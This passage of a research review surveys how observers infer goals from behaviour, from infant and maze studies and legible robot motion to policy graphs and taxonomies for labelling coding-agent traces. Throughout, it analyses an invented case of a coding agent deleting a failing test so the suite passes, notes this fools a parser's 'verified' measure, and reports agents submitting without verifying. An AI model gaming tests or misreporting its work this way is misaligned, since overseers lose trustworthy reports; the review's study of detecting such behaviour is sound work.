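A high score on these benchmarks shows that a recogniser can combine evidence from several actions when somebody has supplied the goals and the rules. Scores with every action visible are weaker evidence of this, because a complete plan ends with its goal achieved, and the recogniser only has to work out the final state and compare it with the list of goals. GPT-4o failed to do this in 59% of Blocks World problems, probably because it lost track of where the blocks were. That is a good reason not to rely on it for long traces, but it is little evidence about whether it can judge motives.

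In the deleted-test example, the final state does not reveal which goal the agent had. The run ends with the same edited code, missing file and 41 passing tests whether the agent wanted to remove an obsolete test, get a clean report or tidy up. An observer could add motives to the list of candidate goals, as in the invented calculation, but would then have to supply likelihoods that no planner can compute from the rules of the domain.

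Benchmarks for open-ended behaviour also lack a clear standard of correctness. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) describes systems that take a recording of someone using an app and write a sentence about what the person was trying to do, without choosing from a list of candidates. A good description should mention only what happened, include everything needed to repeat it, and leave out the rest. The paper notes that someone may have picked a flight for its price or for its departure time, and the recording can look the same in both cases. A description can therefore meet all three requirements without giving the person's reason.

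Researchers could create cases more like the deleted test by giving coding agents the same project with different instructions: repair the discount, get the tests to pass by any means, or remove old files. A recogniser would have to identify the instruction from the actions alone. This would provide known answers and realistic traces, but only for assigned goals. An agent that deletes a test because of something it learned in training may behave differently from one that was told to delete it.

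## Experiments on reading purpose from movement

An observer watching a robot arm or a figure in a game often has to infer its purpose from its movement alone. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1940s, and roboticists have used their findings to design movements that are easier to interpret.

### Moving shapes and efficient routes

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Nearly all the viewers described it as a story about characters who chased and fought one another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) cites later evidence that adults get an impression of minds at work from such films even when experimenters tell them not to interpret the shapes that way. These results show how readily people ascribe purposes, but they don't measure accuracy,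 because the shapes had no purposes to identify.

Infants do something similar. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one, then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight, which suggests they expected it to take the efficient route. In related studies, infants who knew any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal could work out the third. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), by age five children also attribute beliefs and desires to people, assuming that people plan their actions to get the most benefit.

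Gergely and Csibra argued that infants can infer an agent's purpose without any concept of belief, using only a goal, a barrier and the assumption that agents act efficiently. This works only when the agent is right about its surroundings, so it would fail for a coding agent that deleted a test it wrongly believed to be obsolete.

### Judging goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues compared people's judgements with those of computer models. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The experimenters told the viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

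All the models used inverse planning, but they made different assumptions about goals. The simplest was a limiting case that considered only the latest move. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path before judging which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

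| Model's assumption | Judging during the movement | Judging in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The goal is whatever the last move pointed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model because the latest move usually pointed to the same goal as the whole path. Baker and colleagues therefore examined cases where the latest move and the whole path supported different conclusions. In one, the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it and reached a point from which A and B were equally plausible. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap, while the last-move rule rated A and B about equally. When the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B, but the fixed-goal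 model still rated A as more likely.

Anyone who reads a finished trace is in the same position as the people in the second experiment. They were less certain than the people in the first, perhaps because the task was harder or because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens chose where to go. The fixed-goal models did badly in the second experiment because they gave the same answer for every point on a path. The model that best fitted people's judgements allowed the goal to change partway, as the coding agent's goal may have done after step 5.

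The correlations measure how closely the model agreed with people, not whether it was right. The experimenters had chosen B as the destination before they drew the path around the wall, so the viewers who favoured A and the model that matched them were both wrong. The viewers also knew that every alien had a goal and that it was one of three.

### Failed attempts

People can infer a goal that an agent never reaches. *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction* (Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, 2013) builds on an experiment that Andrew Meltzoff published in 1995. Meltzoff gave 18-month-old children unfamiliar toys, such as a dumbbell that came apart. Some children first watched an adult pull it apart three times. Others saw three failed attempts, yet they pulled it apart about as often as the first group. Children who saw the adult handle the toy in other ways,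 or saw only the toy, showed no significant success.

A program that matches actions against a library of successful plans cannot infer the goal of a failed attempt. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka split the task into detecting whether a sequence of actions has a goal and predicting what that goal is. For detection, their model measures how efficient the actions are compared with what a planner would do. They tested it on a simplified version of Meltzoff's demonstrations and on videos of everyday activities, and it gave high ratings to the sequences that people saw as intentional. In a separate test with two-dimensional objects on a screen, it predicted the intended result more accurately than two simpler rules. More than 140 people took part in the experiments.

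Under their definition, someone who reaches for a cup of coffee and spills it has acted intentionally but failed. Other researchers classify the spill as unintentional, partly from cues such as the person saying "oops". The two classifications are compatible because the first concerns the purpose and the second the outcome. The model covers only goals of reaching an end state, so it does not cover dancing, where the movement is the goal, and it may miss the purpose of following somebody at a fixed distance. For the same reason, it would fit an agent that repairs a program better than one that keeps a server running.

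Efficiency alone cannot show that an action has a purpose, because a falling stone also takes a short route. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka mention a further sign of purpose, taking a different route to the same result when circumstances change. Software agents provide evidence of this kind when a tool call fails. If the system had refused to let the coding agent delete test_legacy_discount.py, the project would be unchanged, but an observer could still see that the agent had tried to remove the file. If the agent then set the test software to skip the test, tidying would become a less plausible explanation, because skipping the test would clean up the test report but leave the file in the project.

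### Predictable and legible motion

A robot's movements can also be designed to make its goal clear. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

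Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two objects that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either object. If the arm swings out to the right first, the goal is clear much sooner, although the movement looks odd to someone who knew the goal all along. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score the two properties as follows:

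```
predictability  =  exp(−C(path))
legibility      =  ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt  /  ∫ f(t) dt
```

C is the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. The legibility score is the average probability that an observer would give to the true goal during the movement. This probability is calculated by inverse planning, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. Dragan and Srinivasa's program started with the straight path and changed it step by step to increase the score, which bent the path away from the other object. Animators also exaggerate movements to make their purpose clear, but nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate.

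They then showed people slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. They recruited 432 people online and tested the two properties on separate groups. In the legibility test, viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers earned higher scores. Viewers averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. In the predictability test, people who knew the goal rated how well each movement matched their expectations, and the predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

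HERB's straight path was no more predictable than its curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach for the object, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, another that it would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the bottle from above. People don't share a view of what counts as efficient movement for an unfamiliar machine, even though it seems obvious for a human arm.

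Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second study with 297 usable responses, the dot's path departed further and further from the expected one. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched a video that stopped halfway. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident and less often right than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Observers can therefore add candidate goals during a movement, which the model didn't allow for.

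Later studies have moved towards more realistic conditions. *Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that earlier tests mostly used uncluttered scenes, and it tested legible motion on real robots in front of people, with and without clutter. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) examines whether it matters, when people take a small object from a robot, how early the robot's movement shows which way they will have to grasp it. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), other experiments have found that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better and can increase trust. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses generative models to control how clearly a movement shows its goal.

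Legible motion is evidence of a robot's goal only if the robot's designers want observers to understand that goal. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) extended the mathematics of legible motion to deception, so that a planner can calculate which path will suggest the wrong goal instead of which will reveal the true one soonest.

### Policy graphs

An analyst who cannot inspect an agent's program can still summarise what the agent does over many runs. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) do this with a policy graph in *Policy Graphs and Intention*. They describe each situation by a few facts, such as what the agent is holding, and count how often the agent takes each action there and what situation follows. They then propose a "desire", such as delivering soup at the counter, and calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil it from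 each situation, which they call the intention score. The analyst attributes an intention only if the score reaches a chosen threshold, and explains an action by the intentions whose scores it raises.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent with one failing test deletes the test in 30% of runs and edits the code in the other 70%. Half of the edits work, and the run ends after the edit either way. Before the agent acts, the score for a clean report is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the score for a tidier project is 0.30. Deleting the test raises both to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, only the clean report counts as an explanation for the deletion, because tidying scored too low beforehand. With a threshold of 0.25, tidying also qualifies, and its score rises by more. The score measures how likely an outcome is, which is not enough to distinguish a purpose from a side effect.

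Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on *Overcooked*, a game in which two simulated cooks make and serve onion soup. They watched 1,500 games for each graph and listed three kinds of desire: starting a pot of soup, adding to one and serving. With a threshold of 0.5, the graphs showed that when two cooks had trained together in a cramped kitchen, one did all the cooking and the other did all the serving.

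Another cook had trained with a partner that imitated human players. It often stood holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup, and its score for serving at that point was 0.505. Taking the soup raised the score by 0.08 on average. The score was so low because the partner often fetched a dish too and then couldn't cook, so the cook frequently left the serving to the partner. Under a threshold of 0.51, this cook would not have counted as intending to serve, although it was about as likely to serve as not.

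The list of desires matters at least as much. In a second kitchen, one cook in each pair could not reach the pots or the serving counter, so it had no intentions in the graphs. But the cooks could succeed there only by passing items across a counter, and the pair trained together earned slightly more points than in the cramped kitchen. That cook must have been passing useful items, but passing was not on the list of desires.

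The method also cannot explain a course of action that the analyst never saw the agent take, and it assumes that the agent's next action depends only on its current situation. For a coding agent, the description of that situation would have to include whether the agent had read the test, or the graph would combine informed deletions with careless ones. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did not test whether people find the explanations helpful.

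### Agents with several intentions

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the method to self-driving cars, with hand-written desires such as keeping in lane and behaving properly near pedestrians. A car usually has several of these desires at once. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, gives the example of a car that is about to change lanes but brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The car had been trying to change lanes and stay safe, and it gave up the lane change to stay safe.

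Montese points out that the intention score combines how much an agent seems to want something with how feasible it is, so a cook waiting for onions has a low score for making soup even if it is doing everything it can. She therefore proposes also calculating the "potential intention", the highest score the agent could reach if it always chose the best actions for that desire. If a cook's actual and potential scores are both 0.5, only its circumstances are limiting the score. If its actual score is 0.5 but its potential is 0.95, it is probably pursuing something else or playing badly.

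She plans to use these scores to map which intentions help, hinder or have no effect on one another. In the invented trace, fixing the discount and getting a clean report required the same actions up to step 5 but may have conflicted at step 6. The paper is a short account of doctoral work in progress and has no results yet. It also leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that contain language models.

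### What changes when an action costs almost nothing

Most of these methods need some idea of which actions are efficient. This is easier to judge for movement, because longer routes take more time and effort. Going around the wall counted as evidence against B because it made the route to B longer. A coding agent can delete a test, mark it to be skipped or move it to an archive with one short command each, so an observer can infer little from efficiency about why it chose one of these. Needless steps are also weaker evidence against a goal than they are in movement. An agent loses very little by opening ten irrelevant files, so it may still be pursuing a goal unrelated to them.

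An analyst can assume that an agent tries to keep the number of steps, the computing time or the price of the model's output low, but needs some reason to think that the agent acts that way. The disagreement among the five people about HERB suggests that observers could easily get this wrong. Similarly, robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, have to cover real distances, but whether they prefer short routes depends on what they learned in training.

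A reach also unfolds gradually, so an observer can revise a guess before the hand arrives. Deleting a file happens all at once, so any early evidence of its purpose has to come from the steps before it. If the coding agent had first opened the test and looked up the shop's current discount rule, its purpose would have been more legible, much as the robot arm's is when it swings wide. But those steps take so little effort that an agent trying to look careful could add them too.

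Some software actions do take noticeable time or money, such as running slow tests, paying for a service or waiting for a person's approval. If the shop's tests took an hour to run rather than two seconds, the agent's decision to rerun them at step 7 would be stronger evidence that it cared about the result. Even then, it might have cared only because the developer had asked for all tests to pass.

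## Coding studies of traces: taxonomies of what software agents do

An observer of a software agent often has to infer the purpose of an action from the steps around it. One person can do this by reading a single trace, but not for thousands. Researchers have therefore drawn up categories and labelled every step with them, so that they can count what agents do. In two large attempts from 2026, Gao and colleagues label both agents' actions and what agents write about them, while Badertdinov and Golubev, in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, label only the tool calls.

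### How coders build a taxonomy

The method, qualitative coding, comes from the social sciences, where researchers use it to analyse material such as interviews. A coder reads a passage and gives it a short label, or code, describing what happens in it. After many passages, the coders merge overlapping codes, group narrow ones under broader ones and define each in a codebook. They then try the codebook on new passages. If they need no new codes, the codebook has reached saturation. Gao and colleagues used a form of coding called grounded theory, in which most categories emerge from the material rather than from a theory chosen beforehand.

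Merging codes can remove hints about purpose. One coder might label step 6 of the invented trace "deletes failing test" and another "removes legacy file". If they merge the two into "deletes file", they will agree but lose what each label suggested about the agent's reason.

### Cohen's kappa

Two coders who gave nearly every step the same label would agree most of the time, even if neither read carefully. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by comparing how often the coders agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

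```
κ  =  (observed agreement − chance agreement)  /  (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two coders label 100 steps as either "checking" or "other", and each uses "checking" 20 times. They agree on 15 "checking" steps and 75 "other" steps, so their observed agreement is 0.90. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have been expected to agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the steps. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. If each coder had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

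A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa similarly corrects for chance agreement among three or more coders.

### Where Act·onomy's categories came from

Gao and colleagues took the first categories of their taxonomy, Act·onomy, from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which proposes a scheme called CoALA for organising existing language-model agents and designing new ones. CoALA draws on decades of research into cognitive architectures, which are general designs for how memory, reasoning and learning fit together in a thinking system. It divides an agent's actions into external and internal. External actions, or grounding, deal with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, talking to a person or browsing a website. Internal actions work on the agent's own memory and comprise reasoning, retrieval and learning.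 The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises CoALA's decision process as a cycle in which the agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them and selects one.

CoALA describes how an agent is built, so it is of limited use for labelling a trace. All eight recorded steps of the invented trace would count as grounding in CoALA, because each deals with files, programs or the user.

To get finer categories, Gao and colleagues collected 35 peer-reviewed papers about agents and used a language model to extract 780 sentences describing what the agents do. The team set aside 116 sentences for testing and dropped 99 from papers they judged off-topic, which left 565. For each of these, the language model assigned an existing code or proposed a new one, with a quotation as evidence. Six authors divided up the suggestions and accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded them. The top-level actions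 increased from 6 to 13, then fell to 10 after several rounds of merging, with 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories below them.

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Gao and colleagues said the 565 sentences came from 35 papers. In the November 2026 revision, they changed the number to 20 because the other 15 had supplied only the dropped sentences and the test sentences. They say the off-topic papers included position pieces and theory papers without runtime behaviour, but the 20 they kept still include one position paper and two papers on reinforcement learning theory.

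### The ten actions

| Action | What it covers | Example of a leaf category |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Exchanging information with users, other agents, tools and physical or digital surroundings | Ask for clarification from people |
| Retrieval | Getting information from documents, knowledge bases or the web | Retrieve from local corpus |
| Planning | Working out what to do next | Switch to fallback strategy |
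| Reasoning | Producing new content from information the agent already has | Infer errors |
| Evaluating | Judging quality or correctness | Compare against gold reference |
| Deciding | Committing to one of several options | Select action by score |
| Executing | Carrying out a plan or ending the run | Provide final answer |
| Reflecting | Examining its own earlier steps and failures | Inspect error pattern |
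| Memory | Storing, reading, updating or discarding notes and other records | Compact context window |
| Learning | Changing its knowledge, procedures or parameters in a way that lasts beyond the run | Update source code as procedural memory |

Some of these overlap. Browsing a website belongs to grounding, while getting information from the open web belongs to retrieval. An agent that turns down a request could be communicating a refusal (grounding), declining a query (deciding) or generating a refusal (executing). The codebook illustrates all three with quotations from the same paper, and one quotation appears under both grounding and executing.

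Gao and colleagues tested how well the categories covered other research by applying them to 3,455 descriptions from 211 further papers. The top two levels hardly changed, but new leaf categories kept appearing.

### How far coders agree

Two authors tested the codebook on sentences from the papers they had set aside. They began with 30 sentences in two batches. On the second batch, before any discussion, kappa was 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They spent about an hour and a half working out why they disagreed, clarified the definitions, and then separately coded 20 new sentences. Kappa rose to 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. The May version had reported these same two figures for all 50 sentences, so the revised version describes a cleaner but much smaller test. Kappa between a language model and the main human coder was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for sub-actions.

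These sentences all came from research papers. The new figures in the revision show that people found it much harder to agree about real traces.

| Kappa on passages from traces | Action | Sub-action | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (90 passages) | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Human labels and each of three models (36 passages) | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| The three models together (two sets of ten traces) | 0.76–0.84 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.65–0.68 |

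The two people chose the same leaf category for only 30% of the passages. (The exact percentages of agreement can't come from 90 passages but would fit 64, so some passages may have been left out of the count.) In May, Gao and colleagues had reported that their automatic labelling tool agreed with human coders at every level, with a kappa above 0.81. But they had kept adjusting the tool until it reached substantial agreement, so that figure is weak evidence of how it would perform on new traces.

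Agreement on leaf categories was far higher between models than between models and people, or among people. The samples differ, and the comparison between models covers only passages that all three had selected, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The models may also interpret passages in similar ways that human readers don't share.

### Three agents compared

The labelling tool searches the thought and action in each turn for passages that indicate behaviour, labels each passage at all three levels and keeps the quotation. Gao and colleagues ran it on 300 published traces, 100 from each of three agents. AG2, a multi-agent system, was solving school-style maths problems. HyperAgent, also a multi-agent system, and SWE-agent were repairing software.

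Reasoning and executing were the most common actions for all three agents, and learning was the rarest. AG2 did more evaluating and less retrieval than average. HyperAgent did more reasoning and memory work than average, and was the only agent that did more reflecting. SWE-agent did far more executing and far less reasoning than average. Gao and colleagues attribute these differences to the agents' designs and tasks. For example, they think AG2 did more evaluating because checking answers is important in maths.

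The profiles are stable within this material. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew separate sets of 25 traces, two profiles of the same agent were almost always closer to each other than profiles of different agents. Three labelling models also ranked the ten actions in nearly the same order for each agent. These results don't show what caused the differences between agents, because AG2 was working on a different kind of problem. The HyperAgent sample also contains no tasks recorded as resolved, so that agent's extra reflecting might result from failure. But in a later check on SWE-agent, resolved runs contained about as much reflecting overall as unresolved ones.

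### "Submit anyway, without verifying"

Gao and colleagues also examined two SWE-agent runs in detail. In the first, the agent repaired a fault in a software library called requests in 10 turns. In the second, it worked for 16 turns on Django, a framework for building websites, and failed. Near the end of the failed run, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes. It then wrote that it could not run a Django server and would go ahead and submit, which it did. The tool labelled an earlier passage "conclude success from evidence" and these later ones "plan verification step", "recognize knowledge boundary" and "terminate rollout with submission". Gao and colleagues call the sequence "submit anyway, without verifying".

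None of these four labels is among the 120 leaf categories in the published codebook. The tool can propose new categories when no existing category fits, and presumably did so here. The codebook's validation therefore did not test whether these labels, the most informative in the example, are applied consistently.

In May, Gao and colleagues described a failure mode in which an agent recognises that it cannot check something and then submits. They looked for this sequence in 32 more SWE-agent runs and, in the revision, call it a candidate pattern. It appeared in 4 of 16 unresolved runs and 1 of 16 resolved ones. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance in about a third of such samples. Reflecting made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of unresolved runs and 2.8% in resolved runs, a difference that is less likely to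 be due to chance.

The sequence also doesn't establish the agent's purpose. The agent may have submitted to finish quickly, or because it judged that no test was possible and submitting was the best remaining option. The word "anyway" favours the first explanation, but none of the four labels does.

The opposite pattern can be equally hard to interpret. In one HyperAgent run, the agents could not get Django's own tests to run, so they wrote a small imitation of the relevant code and tested that. Their test passed, but the task is not listed among those HyperAgent resolved. The label "evaluating" would fit whether the agents wanted to find out if the repair worked or only wanted a passing test to report.

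### Labelling tool calls by fixed rules

Badertdinov and Golubev avoid interpreting what agents write by leaving it out. They analysed 143,209 traces from 125 configurations with 117 different models. A configuration, which they also call an agent stack, is a model together with the software that runs it and its settings. The tasks were software repairs from recent public projects. A parser, a program that applies fixed rules, assigns each tool call to one of ten categories:

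- exploring the repository, meaning the project's files
- searching the repository
- reading a file
- changing a file
- running formal tests
- inspecting the changes made so far
- installing packages or building the software
- other operations
- no operation on the repository
- unknown

The parser adds three tags where they apply: whether the target is a test file, whether the change creates, edits or deletes something, and how the agent read a file.

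To check the parser, Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 tool calls, without showing them the parser's labels or whether the task had succeeded. A label became the reference if at least five models gave it. The parser matched the reference for 82.4% of operations. For the tags, agreement was 96.6% on how a file was read, 77.0% on the kind of file affected and 68.8% on the kind of change. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so the parser may do better on ordinary traces. But no person checked the reference labels, so if at least five models misread a command in the same way, a correct parser label would have been counted as an error.

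### Equal success, different workflows

Badertdinov and Golubev used the parser's output to examine whether agents that succeed equally often also work in the same way. They formed 60 pairs of configurations with closely matched success rates and compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. As a control, they split repeated runs of the same configuration in half and compared the two halves.

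| Number of measures with a clear difference | Matched pairs | Two halves of one configuration |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 100% | 30.5% |
| At least two | 100% | 6.4% |
| At least three | 96.7% | 0.8% |

The differences are therefore much larger than ordinary variation between runs. However, two configurations with the same success rate may have solved different tasks, which could explain some of the differences.

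The number of actions an agent takes does not directly measure how much work it did or how carefully it did it. On one task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran through the same software, and each succeeded in all five attempts. Opus averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, compared with 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs for Sol. Part of the gap comes from how much each model puts into one call. Sol made all its edits through short Python programs, while Opus built up files over many shell commands. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models skilled with the command line can combine several operations in a single call.

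Badertdinov and Golubev call Opus "cautious" because it tested more after its last edit. That word suggests a motive, which their parser does not record. Opus may have been guarding against a mistake, or training may have made repeated testing a routine. Settings also affect what an agent does after its last edit. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from the lowest level to one of the higher ones increased the share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit from 12.7% to 66.8%, while the number of test runs hardly changed.

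### Recognising an agent from its profile

Badertdinov and Golubev also tested whether a configuration's habits are distinctive enough to identify it. They split 413 Python projects into two groups and, within each group, summarised each of 111 configurations by eight numbers, such as its share of file reads and how often it switched between kinds of action. They then matched each profile from one group with the most similar profile from the other. The two profiles belonged to the same configuration in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. When they kept only the configurations that ran on the SWE-agent software, the figure was 85.5%.

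The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully control which tasks each configuration attempted. If one configuration had harder tasks than another in both groups of projects, its profile might partly reflect those tasks. A further test with 16 configurations and five programming languages addressed this by comparing each configuration with the average for the same task. It identified the correct configuration in 90.3% of cases, compared with 6.25% for random guessing, although the figure fell to 56.3% for the worst combination of languages.

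Configurations have recognisable habits, but Badertdinov and Golubev interpret the profiles as signatures of the deployed system, not as evidence of its strategies or internal reasoning.

### The two schemes side by side

| | Act·onomy | Rule-based parser |
|---|---|---|
| Unit labelled | A passage from a thought or an action | A tool call |
| Evidence used | Stated reasoning and actions | Tool calls and their results |
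| Level of description | Ten broad functions, divided into 46 and then 120 | Ten operations, with tags for the target, the kind of change and the kind of read |
| Who assigns the labels | A language model | Fixed rules |
| Reliability | Kappa between two people on traces: 0.81, 0.44 and 0.27 at the three levels | 82.4% agreement with the six-model reference; 68.8% on the kind of change |
| Is a purpose recorded? | Not as a separate item, though a quotation may contain a stated reason | No |

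The reliability figures are not directly comparable, because kappa removes agreement due to chance and a percentage does not.

### The deleted test under both schemes

The next table applies the two schemes to the main steps of the invented trace. Another coder might read the Act·onomy codebook differently and choose other labels from it.

| Step | Act·onomy | Rule-based parser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for "discount" | Retrieval | Search the repository |
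| 4. Change line 27 | Executing or grounding | Change a file: edit, not a test |
| 6. Delete the test | Executing or grounding | Change a file: delete, test |
| 7. Run all tests | Evaluating or grounding | Run formal tests |
| 8. Report completion | Executing or grounding | Left out, as the end of the run |

Act·onomy has no leaf category for deleting a file. The nearest is probably "modify digital objects", whose example is adding labels to the buttons and fields of a web page. That category would not show that a file was deleted or that the file was a test, but the command that the tool quotes would show both.

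If the agent had also written "this test covers a discount the shop no longer offers", the tool would probably have added a label for inferring. If it had written "without this test the run will be clean", the tool might have added the same label or one for planning. In either case, an observer would learn more about the agent's purpose from the quotation than from the label.

The parser records that the agent deleted a test. An analyst could use those tags to count how often agents delete tests across all 143,209 traces, and so check the overall rate predicted by the invented probability calculation. The count would not show how often agents with each purpose delete tests. The parser also omits any reason the agent wrote down, and it has no label connecting the deletion to the failed test just before it.

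One of the parser's summary measures would be misleading here. It counts an agent's run as verified if a formal test run passes after the last change to a non-test file. In the invented trace, that change is the edit at step 4. The test run at step 5 fails, so the parser would have recorded the agent's run as unverified if the agent had stopped there. The agent then deletes the failing test, the remaining tests pass, and the parser counts the run as verified. An agent that wanted its work to look finished would improve its record by deleting the test. Badertdinov and Golubev warn that their profiles are rough summaries. An analyst could catch this case by also checking the tag for deleted tests.

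### Labels that mention intent

In other schemes, "intent" generally means the immediate function of a step. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) sorts actions into six categories "by intent, regardless of implementation form", so searching text from the command line and using a specialised code-search tool both count as exploration.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's earlier steps to help classify each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning. Its rules count opening a file as exploration before the agent has changed that file and as verification afterwards. Seven people who labelled 200 steps agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.933). But an agent may reopen a file it has changed just to look up a name for its next edit. The rules would still label that step as verification, and all seven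 people might do the same.

Sahoo and colleagues used these labels to judge how runs succeeded. They compared each of 1,136 successful runs with other successful attempts at the same task and scored it for signs of order and waste. They called 10.7% of the runs "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent reached a correct result through behaviour such as retrying blindly or skipping checks. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models, and it depends on a cut-off that they had chosen using a separate set of runs. The score measures how orderly the agent's work was, so a run in which the agent deleted an inconvenient test could still score well.

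Some studies label agent actions using both rules and a language model's interpretation. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses 18 labels and applies rules first. If a command matches no rule, a language model reads it together with the agent's written thought and chooses up to two labels. Some labels therefore depend on what the agent wrote, which could matter to anyone who distrusts stated reasoning. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) uses rules to identify the action, its effect and the phase of work, and keeps a language model's interpretations in a separate, optional layer that only some of the analyses use. This separation is useful for inferring purpose because an observer can reject the interpretations and still keep the record of what happened.

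*Taxi* (2026) groups similar steps from whatever traces an analyst supplies, rather than using a fixed list of categories. This could reveal a habit that nobody had thought to name, such as deleting tests with "legacy" in the title. Someone would still have to name the group, and both "cleanup" and "hiding failures" would fit the same steps.

### Consistent labels and true ones

A high kappa shows that coders apply a label consistently, but the label may still misstate the agent's purpose. If two coders both read the deletion as tidying, they agree perfectly, yet both are wrong if the agent wanted a clean report. Using more coders helps with carelessness, but not with an assumption they all share. The close agreement between language models on leaf categories calls for particular caution because people did not reproduce it.

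Another weakness of Act·onomy is that its categories come from what researchers say about agents. A researcher who designs a component to look back over failures will naturally write that "the agent reflects", whether or not it actually reflects during a run. Gao and colleagues admitted in May that the codebook captures "narratable, architectural-aspirational moves" and may under-represent silent, low-level behaviour. Their figures support this. Executing accounted for only 1.8% of the descriptions in the 211 papers but about a quarter of the labels in both of the SWE-agent runs they examined closely. Yet it has only 5 of the 120 leaf categories, while reasoning has 22. The vocabulary is therefore least detailed for actions that change something, which are usually the ones whose purpose an investigator wants to know.

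Gao and colleagues call a profile an interpretation, "not a ground-truth account of what agents actually do", and do not claim to have recorded purposes. They advise users to read the profile alongside the traces, which remain the primary evidence. They keep a quotation with every label so that readers can dispute the label. They argue that researchers who each invent their own categories cannot build on one another's findings, and that a shared vocabulary can grow as users submit new codes. In the revision, they limit their claims to comparing broad actions in the settings they sampled and say that finer interpretation and diagnosis need more validation.

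This is a good defence of a descriptive vocabulary, because nobody can test whether a label is accurate until coders apply it consistently. The defence is less helpful to a developer who wants to know why an agent deletes tests, since the answer would have to come from the finer levels, where people agreed least. Gao and colleagues suggest connecting the labels to a model's internal state, for example by training probes to detect reflecting or planning. But a probe trained on coders' labels learns to reproduce them, including any mistakes the coders share.

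## Expert schemes that classify attacks, cheating and unauthorised acts

People who label agent traces mostly describe what the agents do. Specialists in computer security and AI testing also have to decide whether an action was an attack, a breach of the rules or a fault. Their schemes come closer to recording an action's purpose, but analysts usually have to assume part of that purpose before they can apply them.

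### Tactics and techniques in ATT&CK

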